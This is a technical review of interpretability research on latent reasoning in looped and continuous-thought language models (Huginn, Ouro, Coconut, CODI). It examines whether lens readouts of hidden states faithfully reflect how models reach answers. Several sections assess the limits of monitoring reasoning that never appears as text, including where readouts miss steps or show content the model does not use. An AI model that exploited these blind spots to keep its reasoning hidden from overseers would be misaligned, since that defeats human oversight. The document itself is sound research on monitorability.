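BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a report on a 30-hour research sprint, is more optimistic. It uses the coda lens to follow the third digit of the answer, 1091, as Huginn adds 732 and 359. The top token changes from 0 to 9 between rounds 22 and 23. This readout is correct in one clear sense, because a model stopped at round 16 would have written 0. However, it gives a series of draft outputs but doesn't show how the model got from one to the next.

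### Ouro's "faithful snapshot"

The case that the output matrix is the right decoder is much stronger for the looped model Ouro. Zhu and colleagues, who trained Ouro, write that projecting the state into tokens after a loop gives "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents".

They rely on two premises. The first is that they trained the state after every loop to predict the next token. In simplified form, the loss for one token is

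L = Σₜ p(t) · ℓ(t) − β · H(p)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction loss after loop t, p(t) is the probability that the model's exit gate stops there, and the entropy term H(p) keeps the gate from always choosing the last loop. The second premise is that the answer depends on the sequence of states and not on any text that someone decodes from them.

The first premise makes the readout a reliable prediction of the final output. Wang and Reid found that the top token at the end of Ouro's third loop matched the final output 92% of the time, but the top token one layer before the end of the fourth loop matched it only 71% of the time. They conclude that the states are readable "exactly where training made them readable".

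But ℓ(t) has the same target after every loop, the next token of the text. Suppose Ouro has to answer Carmen's problem immediately, and it works out the 30 minutes for crosswords in its second loop. Training rewards the state for projecting onto the answer, 70, and penalises it for projecting onto 30. The readout after that loop will therefore tend to be an early guess at 70, even if the state contains the 30 and the next loop uses it. Training every loop on the next token makes these intermediate answers readable, but it can make the intermediate steps harder to see.

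Wang and Reid's own lens did find an intermediate step in Ouro. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect that a small change in one layer's state h has on a later target state:

J = E[∂h(target) / ∂h], with readout W · J · h

When Ouro processed the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens listed boots, footwear and shoes in the middle layers of the first loop. In the second loop it listed Italy, which is neither in the prompt nor the next word.

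This result depended on the choice of target. When Wang and Reid used the model's final state as the target, the lens listed punctuation throughout the first three loops. They got the meaningful words by using the end of each loop as the target for that loop. Someone who tried only the first target could have concluded that the early loops were empty. On Huginn, the lens worked only within about two rounds of its target, and unevenly spaced targets made content seem to build up over the rounds when it didn't. Even with a well-chosen target, a Jacobian lens misses information that isn't influencing the next token at that moment, so it can't show whether the information is unused or absent.

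### Whether the snapshot explains the answer

The second premise is that the states affect the answer, but a state can do so through features that don't appear in its top tokens. Zhu and colleagues themselves set a higher standard, calling a thinking process faithful if it is procedurally correct and if changing an intermediate state changes the answer accordingly. They write that they could not manipulate the latent reasoning, so they instead checked whether Ouro's answers changed from loop to loop.

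Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora and had the model judge whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. The answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 55.1% of pairs, and those after loops 2 and 4 on 36.1%. They take this as a sign that the model is updating its decision rather than producing a justification for one it has already made.

However, with only two possible answers, random guesses would agree half the time, so agreement of 36.1% suggests that the two loops lean towards opposite answers across the dataset. The model might be revising its answer for each pair, or a later loop might have a different default answer. Comparing how often each loop answers "true" would help separate these explanations.

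Such large changes also seem unusual in ordinary text. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) used each model's own output layers to read eight looped models after every loop. In six of the eight, including all four Ouro models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had reached their final value after the first loop. Many tokens are easy to predict, so this doesn't contradict the result on ambiguous questions. Huginn was slower, with 33% settled after the first loop and 90% only by loops 8 to 11 of 16. For 3% to 11% of the tokens in the prompts, some loop predicted the right next token but the last loop didn't, so an intermediate readout can be correct when the final output is wrong.

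Wang and Reid manipulated Ouro's states by replacing one concept with another along the directions given by the Jacobian lens, then checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of 192 trials when they made the replacement in loops 2 to 4. This is good evidence for part of Zhu and colleagues' view, because changing an intermediate concept changed the answer in the expected way. The rate was 21% when they made the replacement only in loop 2. In the failed trials, the answer implied by the new concept typically ranked 7th at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44th by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Later loops had worked out the original content again. The readout after loop 2 correctly showed that the new answer had become a strong candidate, but it was a poor predictor of the model's final answer.

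So the premises support a claim about what the model would output if it stopped now. That is enough to justify screening a draft for harmful content before a user sees it, one of the uses Zhu and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show that the drafts describe the reasoning faithfully.

A translator that writes sentences about recurrent-depth states would face these problems and others. Wang and Reid review earlier work on reading looped models, as do Olszowiec and colleagues. Both reviews list lenses, probes and analyses of how the states move, but neither mentions a trained translator of this kind. Anyone building one would have to choose which layers to read and would have no written step to use as the label for a given round.

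### The tuned lens on CODI

With CODI, one lens shows a number that another doesn't. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CODI's method. In one problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, but not the final answer, 24. Cywinski and colleagues conclude that the latent vectors don't represent the final answer, because the training traces leave out the last step.

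The developer behind *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* had tried a tuned lens on the same prompt in an earlier post. The correction that a tuned lens learns for each layer consists of a matrix A and a vector b:

W · norm(h + Ah + b)

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a lens whose two trained components start at zero, so it begins as a logit lens. Training then adjusts them to bring the readout closer to the model's final prediction.

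The developer trained several versions of the lens. One, trained on ordinary text using 500 GSM8K problems, showed the number 10 at latent steps 1, 3 and 5. The developer gives 10 as the final answer, but the plain logit lens never showed it. A version trained on latent steps 1, 3 and 5 also showed 10, but one trained on steps 3 and 5 didn't, and one trained on the even steps produced mostly words and line breaks. The model and the prompt were the same each time, so the differences must come from the lenses.

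The optimistic interpretation is that the latent vectors contain the answer in a format the output matrix can't decode, and the correction converts it to one the matrix can. The version of the correction trained on ordinary text supports this, because it couldn't have learned which numbers tend to accompany CODI's latent vectors.

The other explanation is that the number came from the training. The vector b is the same for every state, so if 10 is common in the training data, b can raise its rank whatever the state contains. The version trained on steps 1, 3 and 5 listed only numbers, even at the position before the latent reasoning began, which looks like such a bias. It also gave unusable readouts for ordinary activations, and *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* reports the same failure for a version trained on steps 1 to 6. That failure may not indicate bias, since a correction that suits one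 format may not suit another.

The 10 that the lens showed is also a problem, because the correct answer is 24. If CODI answered 10, perhaps by adding 3, 5 and 2, then the lens showed the model's own mistake, which would be fairly good evidence that the lens was reading the state. If CODI answered 24, then 10 wasn't its final answer. The pattern of odd steps is also doubtful, because when the developer measured how often the final answer appeared across many problems, the rate peaked at steps 2 and 4, whether counting only the top token or the top ten.

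To distinguish the two readings, the developer could train a second tuned lens on the same latent vectors, but pair each vector with the target from a different problem. This lens would learn which numbers are common, but not which vector goes with which number. If both lenses showed the model's answer equally often on new problems, the number would be coming from the lens's training. If the first lens did better, the vectors would have to contain something specific to the problem.

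The lens could still be picking up only the numbers in the question. To check, the developer could change the last sentence of the prompt to "Then 2 more people join". The prompt would still contain 3, 5 and 2, but the correct answer would be 10. If the model answers the original prompt with 24 and the new one with 10, a lens that reads the result should show 24 and then 10, while a lens that picks up only the numbers in the question would probably show much the same list for both.

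## Arithmetic traces checked by changing the problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a larger test, changing numbers in 460 arithmetic problems to see whether the numbers decoded from Coconut and CODI changed to match. They read the thoughts with the logit lens and assembled the decoded numbers into steps with a search program rather than a trained translator. Before this test, they checked whether the models needed their thoughts at all.

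### Stopping the reasoning early

Both models normally produce six thoughts before they answer. To make a model answer early, the researchers inserted the token that ends latent mode after zero, one, two or more thoughts. In one problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and each pail contains 5 litres. The model answered 85 with zero thoughts or one, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four or more. It therefore needed four of its six thoughts, or 67%, to settle on its final answer.

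The table shows the average share of the reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing. For the models that write out their reasoning, the researchers removed whole steps.

| Base model | Problems | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8k (arithmetic) | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA (logic) | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA (logic) | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
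| Llama, 1 billion | GSM8k (arithmetic) | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama, 1 billion | ProsQA (logic) | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, 1 billion | PrOntoQA (logic) | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the latent-reasoning models almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. One ProsQA puzzle requires the steps "Tom is a bompus", "every bompus is a wumpus" and "every wumpus is a zhorpus". Even if a translator correctly read the second step from a Coconut thought, that step wouldn't explain the answer "zhorpus", because the model would have given that answer without the thought.

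PrOntoQA may be too easy, because every problem in it can be solved by always moving to the category with the most onward links, which a model could find by counting how often the prompt mentions each category. ProsQA was designed to require more search, and *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that the thoughts change there in a way that resembles a search. Categories further along the chain tended to gain probability at later thoughts, with a rank correlation of 0.833. Later thoughts kept changing the leading candidate even after the correct answer took the lead, with a correction rate of 16.1% and a reversal rate of 15.6%. This is evidence that the thoughts are active, but the probabilities come from decoding the thoughts, and a model can run through candidates in its thoughts without using them to answer.

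Coconut's gain on ProsQA seems to come from what the model learns during training, not from the latent thoughts it produces when it answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, write out their steps or use latent thoughts, depending on a control token. The GPT-2 version trained with Coconut's method scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without latent thoughts, while a separate GPT-2 trained only to answer directly scored 76.0%.

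On arithmetic, the same comparison gives mixed results. Latent thoughts raised the GPT-2 CODI model's score from 27.8% to 33.7%, made almost no difference to either Coconut model, and lowered the Llama CODI model's score from 36.1% to 33.7%. But Cywinski and colleagues trained a Llama CODI model in the same three modes and found that latent thoughts raised its score from 36.7% to 41.6%.

But a model that could have learned to answer without its thoughts may still depend on them if it was never trained to do so. In the ordinary models, which had no training in answering directly, the researchers replaced each thought with the average thought for that position. Accuracy on the logic problems hardly changed. On GSM8k, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut on GPT-2 and by 25.0 to 31.5 points for the two CODI models, but by only 5.8 points for Coconut on Llama. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*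 (2026) reports a similar contrast for CODI when its thoughts are removed. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also reports that Coconut relied on shortcuts, though least with GPT-2 on GSM8k. Arithmetic is therefore the place to look for readouts that could explain an answer, and for Coconut, GPT-2 is a better model to study than Llama.

### Searching backwards from the answer

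The gold trace for Carmen's puzzles forms a tree with the answer, 70, at the top. Below it are 30 and 40. Below 30 are the numbers that produce it, 10 and 3, and below 40 are 5 and 8.

The search program is given the ten highest-scoring tokens from each thought. It first checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model answers. It then goes through the thoughts from last to first, looking for 30 and 40. Once it finds 30, it searches earlier thoughts for 10 and 3. The search succeeds only if it finds every number in the tree, with each result appearing later than the numbers that produce it.

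Many problems have more than one valid solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternative traces from another dataset, for a median of five per problem. In a second version of the search, the program could take the numbers at the bottom of the tree from the question. For problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found:

- the original gold trace in 54% of cases
- any known gold trace in 65%
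- any known gold trace in 93%, when numbers from the question could serve as operands

As a baseline, the researchers had the program look for five traces from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time, even when it could use the question's numbers. So ten tokens per thought aren't enough to spell out an arbitrary trace.

Coconut on GPT-2 gets only about a third of the test problems right, so the 93% amounts to about 31% of all of them.

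### How much of the trace comes from the question

When the program can take numbers from the question, the model's thoughts on Carmen's problem only have to supply 30 and 40. A two-step problem needs just one number from the thoughts, and a one-step problem needs none. Access to the question's numbers matters even more for the other models. For CODI and for Coconut on Llama, the search found a gold trace in 65% to 71% of correct answers with those numbers but in only 8% to 17% without them. Their thoughts generally contain the results of calculations but not the numbers that went into them.

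A model can look back at the question for the 10 and the 3, so it has little need to store them again. This isn't a flaw in the model, but it limits what the readout shows. The lens rarely lists a multiplication or addition sign either, so the researchers left the operations out of the search. If the lens shows 30 and then 40, only the gold trace shows 30 as 10 × 3. The search would also succeed if the model had reached 30 by subtracting 5 + 5 from 40.

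The question's numbers also make the random traces too easy to reject. A trace about baking biscuits that contains a 12 fails if 12 appears in neither Carmen's question nor the thoughts, whatever else the thoughts contain. A harder test would use Carmen's own numbers and reach the right answer by a different route, such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 3 = 6, 6 + 8 = 14 and 14 × 5 = 70. If the search found 2, 6 and 14 nearly as often as 30 and 40, its success would be weak evidence of which route the model had taken. I wouldn't expect that result, given how rarely the random traces succeed.

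 The experiment would still be worth running, because it would test the route and not just the numbers.

The search finds gold traces less often on longer problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share of correct answers with a gold trace falls from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it falls from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to a limit on how long a trace the models can maintain. But the percentages include only correct answers, so the models solved most of these five-step problems without a complete trace that the search could find.

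Some of these failures come from the search. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold trace computes 36, 46 and a subtotal of 76 before reaching 122. Coconut's thoughts showed 36, 46 and 122 but never 76, so the model had probably added the three amounts in one step. No trace on the list did this, so the search failed. In another problem, the expected 21 was missing, but the tokens 210 and 2100 were present.

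The researchers conclude that their figures are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. That is fair for missed solutions like Rani's, but it doesn't account for the help from the question's numbers, which pushes the figures up.

### Gold traces behind wrong answers

When the search was allowed to use the question's numbers, it also found a gold trace for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, adding the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still reported the correct solution, because Coconut's thoughts contained the 40 and 60 was sixth on the list at the answer position.

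The gap between right and wrong answers also comes partly from the method. The program stops unless the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always the case when the model answers correctly, but only 46.5% to 56.0% of the time when it answers wrongly. Among the wrong answers that pass this check, the search finds a gold trace 43% to 77% of the time, which is much closer to the rate for correct answers. Cywinski and colleagues also found that the intermediate results had high probability in CODI's thoughts even when the final answer was wrong, so a model may often get the early steps right and go wrong at the end.

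### Building a trace without a reference solution

Backtracking can only find a solution that somebody has already written down. The second method, forward chaining, starts from the thoughts. At each thought, the program takes the highest-scoring whole number as the result of a step, then tries every way of computing that number from two or three operands. These can come from the question, earlier steps or the preceding readout.

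Several calculations usually fit the number at a given thought. To choose between them, the program makes three copies of the problem for each candidate, each with one operand changed, and checks whether the number at the same thought changes as it should if the candidate is correct. It then works back from the step that produces the model's answer, keeping the steps whose results later steps use.

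In the researchers' worked example, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the problem asks for the total. CODI on Llama correctly answered 390, and its third thought showed 17. Two calculations could explain the 17, namely 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. The program tested each on three of these four twins:

| Change to the prompt | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Third thought | Model's answer | Correct answer |
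|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 410 | 410 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 400 | 380 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 780 | 780 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 367 | 370 |

The readout fits 22 − 5 every time, which is good evidence that the model computed the number of Izzy's medals. The logit lens can't subtract, and 16 and 18 weren't in the prompts, so the model must have worked them out. A bias towards common numbers in the lens wouldn't make the readout change with the problem. The same test would provide much weaker evidence with a trained translator, which could do the subtraction itself.

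The second row is stronger evidence that the readout is faithful, though it is only one example. When Izzy has 6 fewer medals, the two of them have 22 + 16 = 38 together, but CODI's fifth thought showed 40 and the model answered 400. The 40 looks like the model's own mistake, visible in the readout before it reached the answer. A translator relying on its own arithmetic would probably have written 38.

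Each step passed its checks, but the order of the steps may still be wrong. In the original problem, the program produces the trace 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, taking the 39 from the fifth thought. But 39 was already the top number at the second thought, before the 17 appeared. The program couldn't make 39 from the numbers available at that point, so it left it unexplained. CODI may have worked out the total directly, as 22 + 22 − 5. Cywinski and colleagues observed that their CODI model could partly compute intermediate results and the final answer from the prompt alone.

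### One, two or three checks

For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found and verified a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three checks, 84% when each step had to pass two, and 67% when each step had to pass all three.

Requiring a candidate to pass only one check is a lenient standard. The false candidate, 5 + 22 − 10, passed one of its three checks. If a false candidate has a one-in-three chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it will pass at least one 70% of the time, at least two 26% of the time and all three 4% of the time. The program also tries another candidate whenever one fails, which makes it more likely that a false one will pass by chance.

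Requiring all three has the opposite problem: it can reject genuine traces, because the model has to solve every twin in the same way and without a slip. If the model handles each check correctly 90% of the time, a genuine three-step trace will pass all nine of its checks only 39% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer the looser thresholds for this reason. The 67% is the more persuasive figure, since few false traces should pass nine checks, and the true share could well be higher.

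Verified traces were much less common behind wrong answers than behind correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2. The researchers suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, which may cause the error. They also propose that a verified trace could indicate that an answer is right.

Another explanation is that forward chaining recognises only correct arithmetic. In the last row of the table, the thoughts showed 16 and then 37, both correct, but the model answered 367 instead of 370. A search could recover the first two steps but would probably find no calculation leading to 367, so it would yield no verified trace. A person reading the same numbers could see roughly where the model went wrong. A missing trace may be a useful warning about the answer, but it doesn't show that the thoughts were unreadable.

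### Which problems and models qualify

Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified for forward chaining, because every number had to be a single token and no number could appear twice. Baldur's problem doesn't qualify because it has 5 pails and 5 litres, and the program couldn't determine which 5 to change. Each step also has to depend, directly or through earlier steps, on a number in the prompt, so the program can't check a step that relies entirely on outside knowledge, such as multiplying 7 days by 24 hours to get the hours in a week. Logic problems are also difficult to check, because many steps have the same result, "true" or "false".

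The method also assumes that each thought performs the same step in every twin. The regular pattern that Cywinski and colleagues found in CODI supports this, but their problems came from 20 fixed templates. A model that moved steps to different thoughts when a number changed would fail the checks even if it reasoned correctly.

Both Coconut and CODI also learned from gold traces, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this may be why the traces can be found. Coconut on Llama had the same kind of training, yet its share of verified traces was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2. It also settled on its answer after less than a quarter of its thoughts and lost only 5.8 points when its thoughts were averaged. It seems to do less of its computation in the thoughts, which would leave less there to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that the logit lens may not work at all for a model that learned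 latent reasoning without any written steps.

Finally, forward chaining edits the prompt and doesn't directly edit the thoughts. When Izzy's 5 becomes a 6, the model processes a new question from the start, and everything that depends on that number can change at once. A 16 in the third thought would pass the check even if the model never used it to get the answer. The averaged thoughts show that arithmetic answers depend on the thoughts in general, but not that this answer depended on this number. To test that, researchers have to change the thought and keep the prompt the same. Cywinski and colleagues did this when they overwrote CODI's fifth thought, and the answer sometimes changed to match.

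## Readable thoughts that do not drive the answer

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues examined whether the readable content of Coconut's and CODI's thoughts affects the answer. They first checked whether the best-known patterns in latent thoughts also appear in models that lack the mechanism behind them. Then they interfered with the thoughts to see whether the answers changed.

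### The same patterns in control models

The researchers trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2, once on arithmetic (GSM8k) and once on the category puzzles of ProsQA. They compared them with four controls:

- a pause-token model, which goes through Coconut's training stages but has learned filler tokens where the thoughts would be, so no hidden state ever returns as input
- a Coconut model with a disturbed curriculum, which trained on a stage other than the scheduled one with probability 0.3
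- a GPT-2 that learned to write out its steps
- plain GPT-2, with no training on either task

The last two never produce thoughts, so the researchers forced thought positions into their input.

On ProsQA, the pattern in question is a search. Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's thoughts as a breadth-first search, which looks at every category one link from the start, then every category two links away, and so on. To see how far the search has got after some number of thoughts, researchers end latent mode, add the word "Every" and compute how probable each category name is as the next words:

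p(category) = ∏ᵢ p(tokenᵢ | context, "Every", earlier tokens of the name)

In a search, this probability should start out spread over several categories and gradually concentrate on those that lead to the answer.

Coconut showed this pattern, but so did the pause-token model, which feeds no state back. Training with the disturbed curriculum reversed it, so that probabilities were high for nearby categories and fell at greater depth. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the order of the training stages than on the recurrence. Aswal and colleagues also found that the total probability of all the candidates closely tracked the probability of the correct ones, which leaves little probability for wrong candidates that the model is still considering. These results only cover shallow searches, because just 26 of the 500 test puzzles had enough categories to compare five links from the start.

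In the arithmetic pattern, the scratchpad, the logit lens finds intermediate results in the thoughts. Overall, the pause-token model's positions matched the gold results more often than CODI's. CODI tends to alternate between thoughts that decode to results and thoughts that decode to formatting, and the two Coconut models and the written-reasoning model alternated in a similar way. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the gold steps much less well for later steps.

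Plain GPT-2 scored near zero on both patterns, so the lens wasn't inventing the numbers. (The paper's introduction suggests that such patterns emerge even in an untrained model, but the only one that plain GPT-2 clearly showed was heavy attention to the forced positions.)

The pause-token model is a good control for claims about recurrence, but a weaker one for claims about whether a model uses a readable value to answer. A pause token still passes through all twelve layers of GPT-2 and can attend to the question, so the model could multiply 10 by 3 at that position and use the result. Finding a 30 there shows that a model can produce a readable 30 without continuous thoughts, but the model may still use that 30 to compute its answer.

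### Taking the thoughts away

To test for use, Aswal and colleagues removed every thought when the models answered. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the GPT-2 models:

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
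| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

The puzzle columns agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping tests, so the search pattern is a poor explanation of Coconut's accuracy.

On arithmetic, the drop from 35.7% to 7.7% probably exaggerates what Coconut's thoughts contribute. Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 scored 16.5% when they trained it to answer directly, more than twice Coconut's score without its thoughts. Coconut's last training stages used six thoughts, so removing them gives the model an unfamiliar format, which must account for some of the lost accuracy.

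The disturbed-curriculum model did better without its thoughts, possibly because it went back to writing out its reasoning. Its extra training stages presumably included the first one, in which the model gets no thoughts and writes out every step. If removing the thoughts returned it to that mode, its 39.1% should be compared with the written-reasoning model's 41.9%. The same explanation fits the Llama version, which scored 51.7% with thoughts and 49.4% without, close to the 53.3% for written reasoning. Checking whether the outputs contained written steps would settle the question.

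### Restoring one part of a run

A model that normally uses its thoughts may also answer without them by switching to a different method. Causal tracing avoids this problem by leaving the thoughts in place and changing their contents.

The method needs three runs. In the clean run, the model solves Carmen's problem, and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it solves a partner problem with a different answer, such as Baldur's pails of water. The patched run repeats Baldur's problem, but with one of the activations saved from Carmen's. If that activation determines the answer, the output should move back towards 70. Aswal and colleagues measure this at each site s, which is a combination of a layer and a position:

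IE(s) = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

IE stands for indirect effect. Each KL term is the divergence between the clean run's next-token probabilities and those of the other run, averaged over the answer tokens. If the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run is 4 and the patch reduces it to 1, the indirect effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean run's probabilities, and a negative value means it increased the divergence.

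On the puzzles, restoring the question's activations recovered the clean answer, while restoring the thoughts recovered almost none of it. On arithmetic with GPT-2, restoring all the thoughts together worked better than restoring any other set of positions, for both Coconut models and for CODI. This is strong evidence that the models use the thoughts, because the thoughts from Carmen's problem overrode a question about Baldur. Restoring a single thought had only a small effect.

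With Llama, restoring CODI's thoughts still worked well on arithmetic, but restoring Coconut's did almost nothing, even though removing them had cut its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Removing the pause-token model's positions cut accuracy even more, from 26.8% to 3.9%, and restoring them didn't help either. For these models, performance seems to depend on having something in the slots, but the problem-specific content seems to matter little, as Wei and colleagues found with RoT. However, a low indirect effect doesn't quite prove that the content is unused, because the wrong question is still present and can steer the model back to the wrong answer.

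### Influence in a few directions

The answer may depend on only some combinations of the numbers in a thought. To find these, Aswal and colleagues computed, for many problems, the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. They kept the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of these gradients' energy (their summed squares), arranged them as the columns of a matrix B, and rescaled only that part of the thought:

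h ← h + (α − 1) · B Bᵀ h

Setting α to 0 deletes the part, and setting it above 1 amplifies it.

Coconut's set contained about 12 directions on average for the puzzles and 127 for arithmetic, out of 768. Deleting these directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in all the models, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. On the puzzles, deleting them did not change accuracy. However, amplifying them by up to 100 times changed puzzle answers for Coconut and the pause-token model, and did so more often than amplifying random directions.

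Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, so classifying a thought as either "used" or "bypassed" is too crude. The arithmetic results support this well. The evidence from the puzzles is weaker, because a thought with one component multiplied by 100 is nothing like the thoughts the model produces. If the answer changes, this shows that the thought could influence the model, but not that it normally does. The researchers acknowledge that their interventions can push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

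On the puzzles, the sensitive part makes up only 2.6% of the length of Coconut's thoughts, or about 0.07% of their squared length. Training a natural language autoencoder on these thoughts would therefore barely reward it for describing that part.

### Experiments that find more in the thoughts

Other studies have found thoughts that affect the answer much more. Cywinski and colleagues replaced CODI's thoughts with averages taken over other prompts. When those prompts had the same intermediate value, accuracy didn't change. When they had different values, replacing the third or fifth thought lowered accuracy notably, but replacing any of the others had no effect.

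They then averaged the question's activations over 50 variants of each template to obscure its numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while thoughts with different values didn't help, so the improvement comes from the intermediate values themselves. But the thoughts recovered only about a third of the normal accuracy, so on most problems the model also needs the numbers in the question.

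Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a tiny CODI model, with three layers, on a task that leaves less room for alternative routes. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to update a running state:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With inputs 4, 7 and 6, the intermediate state is 4 × 7 + 1 = 29, and the answer is 29 × 6 + 1 = 175, or 25 modulo 50. The logit lens showed the intermediate state at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

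To find out where the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input and restored activations from the clean run. Restoring the marker that starts latent mode recovered up to 100% of the lost answers, depending on the layer. Restoring the first thought recovered around 80% and the second around 70% in the earlier layers, but restoring later thoughts recovered none. The 29 was therefore readable at six thoughts but affected the answer only at the first two and at the marker. The last input bypassed the thoughts. Restoring it there never helped, while restoring it just before the answer recovered all the lost answers.

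With three steps, the model formed both intermediate states. With four or more, the lens and linear probes reliably found only the last one, or sometimes the last two, even when the task had 31 steps. Liang and Pan explain this with the arithmetic of remainders. With a modulus of 50, for example, multiplying any state by 10 gives 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of the earlier history stops mattering. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 lose information in this way. With a prime modulus such as 41, none do, and the model has to keep track of the whole history. CODI's accuracy was 8.7% for 41, compared with 44.0% for 50, and the readable intermediate state disappeared for 41. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both. Accuracy was also low for 46 and 49, which aren't prime, but the explanation is still a convincing account of why a model might skip steps that a gold trace includes.

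*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* makes the boldest claim. Chang, Bai and colleagues found that a simple linear map could largely recover the states of written reasoning from a Coconut-style model's thoughts, and they call the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning steps. They then transplanted the whole sequence of thoughts from one problem into another and report that this transfers a "reasoning plan" better than transplanting written text:

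| Intervention | Answers that changed | Shift towards the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant all thoughts | 2.5% | 48.3% |
| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | – |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | – |

These numbers support the opposite conclusion. If the last column gives the share of changed answers that moved to the donor's, the transplant transferred an answer in about 1.2% of cases, compared with 28.5% for written reasoning. If it gives the share of all cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3% is close to the 50% expected by chance. The model also keeps 89.3% of its answers when every thought is removed, so it can't depend on them very much.

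Chang and colleagues changed 24.1% of answers with a small step along the gradient that favours the correct answer. The model therefore responds to what is in the slots. But they computed the step from the correct answer, so it adds information that the thought may never have contained. This model's thoughts seem to be the clearest case of vectors that are readable and steerable but mostly unused.

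A readout that lists the steps in order could also suggest a dependence between them that isn't there, as with the earlier version of CALR. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes setting one thought at a time to zero and measuring the effect on what the model would answer at each later thought. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. In Coconut and CODI, the effect often skipped several thoughts, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last.

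### When answers stop following the premises

The task explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A ProsQA question offers two possible answers, and a model may be able to choose between them from the question alone. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested Coconut and CODI throughout training to see how this develops.

They edited one sentence in each puzzle so that the other answer became correct. Suppose the puzzle about Tom asks whether he is a zhorpus or a lempus. Changing "every wumpus is a zhorpus" to "every wumpus is a lempus" should change the answer, and a search program confirmed that it did for each of the 405 puzzles they used. They then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle also followed the edit:

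CFR = p(new answer on the edited puzzle | correct answer on the original)

Counterfactual responsiveness (CFR) was 72.5% for written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI at the checkpoints with the best validation scores. Coconut was the most accurate of these models on the original puzzles, so it must have relied heavily on something that the edit left unchanged.

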